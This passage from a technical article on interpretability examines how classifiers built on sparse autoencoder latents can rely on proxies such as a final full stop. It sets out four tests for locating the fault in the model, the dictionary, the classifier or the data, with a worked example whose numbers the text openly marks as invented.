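In another task, a fault in the data could easily be mistaken for a fault in the dictionary. The probes had to distinguish human writing from text by ChatGPT-3.5, and the best single latent, which fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, reached an AUC of 0.82. Kantamneni and colleagues then found from the final tokens that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The baseline had learned something similar, since it responded most strongly to punctuation when they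 ran it on 2.8 million tokens of general text.

A latent for punctuation is no more a defect in a dictionary than a latent for gender, and whether it is a proxy depends on the task. Another latent, which apparently tracks text length, had an AUC of 1.00 on a task whose name suggests the label was length. It also had an AUC of about 0.99 on three news-category tasks, where length was presumably a proxy.

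Wrong labels can also mislead an evaluation. On a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent seemed to perform modestly, with an AUC of 0.76, but many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels were in fact ungrammatical. By majority vote, three language models classified 25 per cent of a sample of the labels as wrong. On those examples, the latent agreed with the vote more often than the baseline did. Scoring the latent against the original labels would therefore penalise it for tracking grammar.

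These experiments, like SAEBench's sparse probing, left out the model's later layers, so they are not evidence about what the model uses. Marks, who helped develop SHIFT, objected in an online discussion that sparse probing doesn't test whether a dictionary has decomposed the activations correctly. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not give probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. He thinks a fairer test is to let a person keep or remove latents based on what they mean, which the pruning experiment approximates.

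Another participant replied that the large gap between SAE probes and ordinary probes still counted against the dictionaries, because it suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. This participant said the SAEs might be poor, or harmful intent might not be a single concept in the model. A third commenter proposed that the model may have a concept that correlates at 0.98 with the benchmark's definition of harmful intent. A dictionary that found the model's concept would do slightly worse on the benchmark but might better predict when the model refuses a request.

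### Four tests for locating the fault

When a classifier built on latents relies on a proxy, the fault may lie in the model, the dictionary, the classifier or the data. Four questions help locate it.

| Question and test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the model represent the intended signal?** Train a probe on raw activations from balanced data and test it on new balanced data. | The layer contains the signal separately from the proxy. The model may not use it. | A linear probe can't find the signal at this layer, so the dictionary is probably not what lost it. The signal may exist in another layer or a nonlinear form. |
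| **Does the dictionary separate the signal from the proxy?** Vary each while holding the other fixed, and compare the latents' activations and directions. | A classifier could use the signal without the proxy. If it relies on the proxy anyway, its training or the choice of latents is responsible. | If the raw probe succeeded, the dictionary merged the two or failed to capture the signal. |
| **Does the model's own output use the signal?** Change its latents, run the remaining layers, and do the same for the proxy and for random latents. | The output depends on those latents on these inputs. If the proxy's latents have an effect too, the model shares the classifier's fault. | These latents have no detectable effect. The model may still use the signal through other latents or the reconstruction error. |
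| **Does the signal's relation to the label hold when the proxy varies separately?** Edit one while keeping the other, or collect data in which they vary separately. | The signal predicts the label under the variations tested. It need not be a cause. | The relation depended on the original data, or on conditions that have changed. |

This example is based on the full-stop case, but its numbers are invented. In the training data, 90 per cent of AI texts and 10 per cent of human texts end in a full stop. A classifier uses the one latent whose average activation differs most between the two kinds of text. The classifier is right 90 per cent of the time on similar data but only 50 per cent of the time on a balanced set of 400 texts, with 100 for each combination of author and ending.

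**The model's representation.** A probe trained on the raw activations of other balanced texts correctly identifies the author of 91 per cent of the 400 texts, including at least 88 per cent of those in each group. The model therefore represents something about authorship besides the final full stop, presumably the wording. If the accuracy had been 52 per cent, a new dictionary for this layer would have been unlikely to help.

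**The dictionary.** The table gives the average activations of two latents and, for the next test, the model's own average answer.

| Author and ending | Full-stop latent | Wording latent | Model's log-odds of "yes, an AI wrote this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, full stop | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| AI, no full stop | 0 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| Human, full stop | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Human, no full stop | 0 | 0.2 | −1.5 |

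The wording latent's activation differs by 1.2 between AI and human texts with the same ending, but by only 0.1 between endings when the author is held fixed. The full-stop latent depends only on the ending. Activations can't rule out that a latent's decoder direction mixes the two signals, so the researcher also ablates the wording latent and applies probes trained on balanced data. The authorship probe's accuracy drops from 91 to 70 per cent, while a probe for full stops stays at 99. Ablating the full-stop latent has the opposite effect, which shows that the dictionary has separated the two signals.

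The classifier nevertheless selected the full-stop latent because its average differs more between AI and human texts in the training data. The full-stop latent averages 1.8 for AI texts and 0.2 for human ones, a difference of 1.6, while the wording latent averages 1.49 and 0.21, a difference of 1.28.

Good scores for reconstruction or interpretability could not have replaced this test, because both can be high when a dictionary recovers known features poorly, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). If the wording latent had instead fired at 1.5 for AI texts with a full stop and 0.2 for every other group, and no other latent had tracked authorship, the dictionary would probably have been at fault. The researcher could then have tried a higher L0, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too low an L0 makes latents mix correlated concepts.

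**The model's own output.** The classifier reads the latents directly, so its mistakes are not evidence about the model's later layers. To test those, the researcher asks the language model whether an AI wrote each text and measures the log-odds of "yes". On average, the model is wrong about AI texts that don't end in a full stop and human texts that do. Setting the full-stop latent to zero in texts that end in a full stop lowers the log-odds by 2.0. Setting the wording latent in AI texts to its typical value for human texts lowers them by 0.6, and changing random latents of similar activity shifts them by 0.1. The model uses both signals but relies more on the full stop, so the dictionary has exposed a weakness that the model shares with the classifier. As with the two-term classifier, measuring only accuracy could have missed the effect, because on average the model is right about two of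 the four groups with or without the full-stop latent.

If neither latent had affected the output, the researcher would have needed to try other latents or methods before concluding that the model ignores authorship. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues found that SAE latents were no better than neurons for locating the variables a model uses, while a supervised method that learns its own directions did best. A second dictionary can also give a different answer. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports that intervening with each of 15 dictionaries had more effect than a random direction of the same size. The effect varied between dictionaries, and reconstruction accuracy didn't predict which ones would work.

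**The relation to the label.** Adding or removing a final full stop changes the proxy but not the author. This edit changes the classifier's answer for all 400 texts and the language model's log-odds by 2.2 on average. It changes the answer of the probe from the first test for only 3 per cent of the texts.

The edit shows what each classifier responds to, but it cannot show whether wording will remain a good sign of authorship. Neither can the balanced set, because the researcher chose its texts from the same sources. The researcher therefore collects texts from a second website, where 80 per cent of both AI and human texts end in a full stop. The full-stop classifier is right for 80 per cent of the AI texts and 20 per cent of the human ones, or half overall if the two are equally common. The probe is right for 89 per cent, but its accuracy falls to 64 per cent on texts by a newer AI system.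 The link between wording and authorship held across websites but not across AI systems, which makes sense because wording is an effect of authorship and different authors write differently.

Replacing the dictionary would fix none of these faults. A classifier that used the wording latent would avoid the full-stop error on the balanced texts, but it would still need examples from the newer system. The language model's own answers would stay the same unless someone changed the model or intervened on its full-stop latent while it ran.
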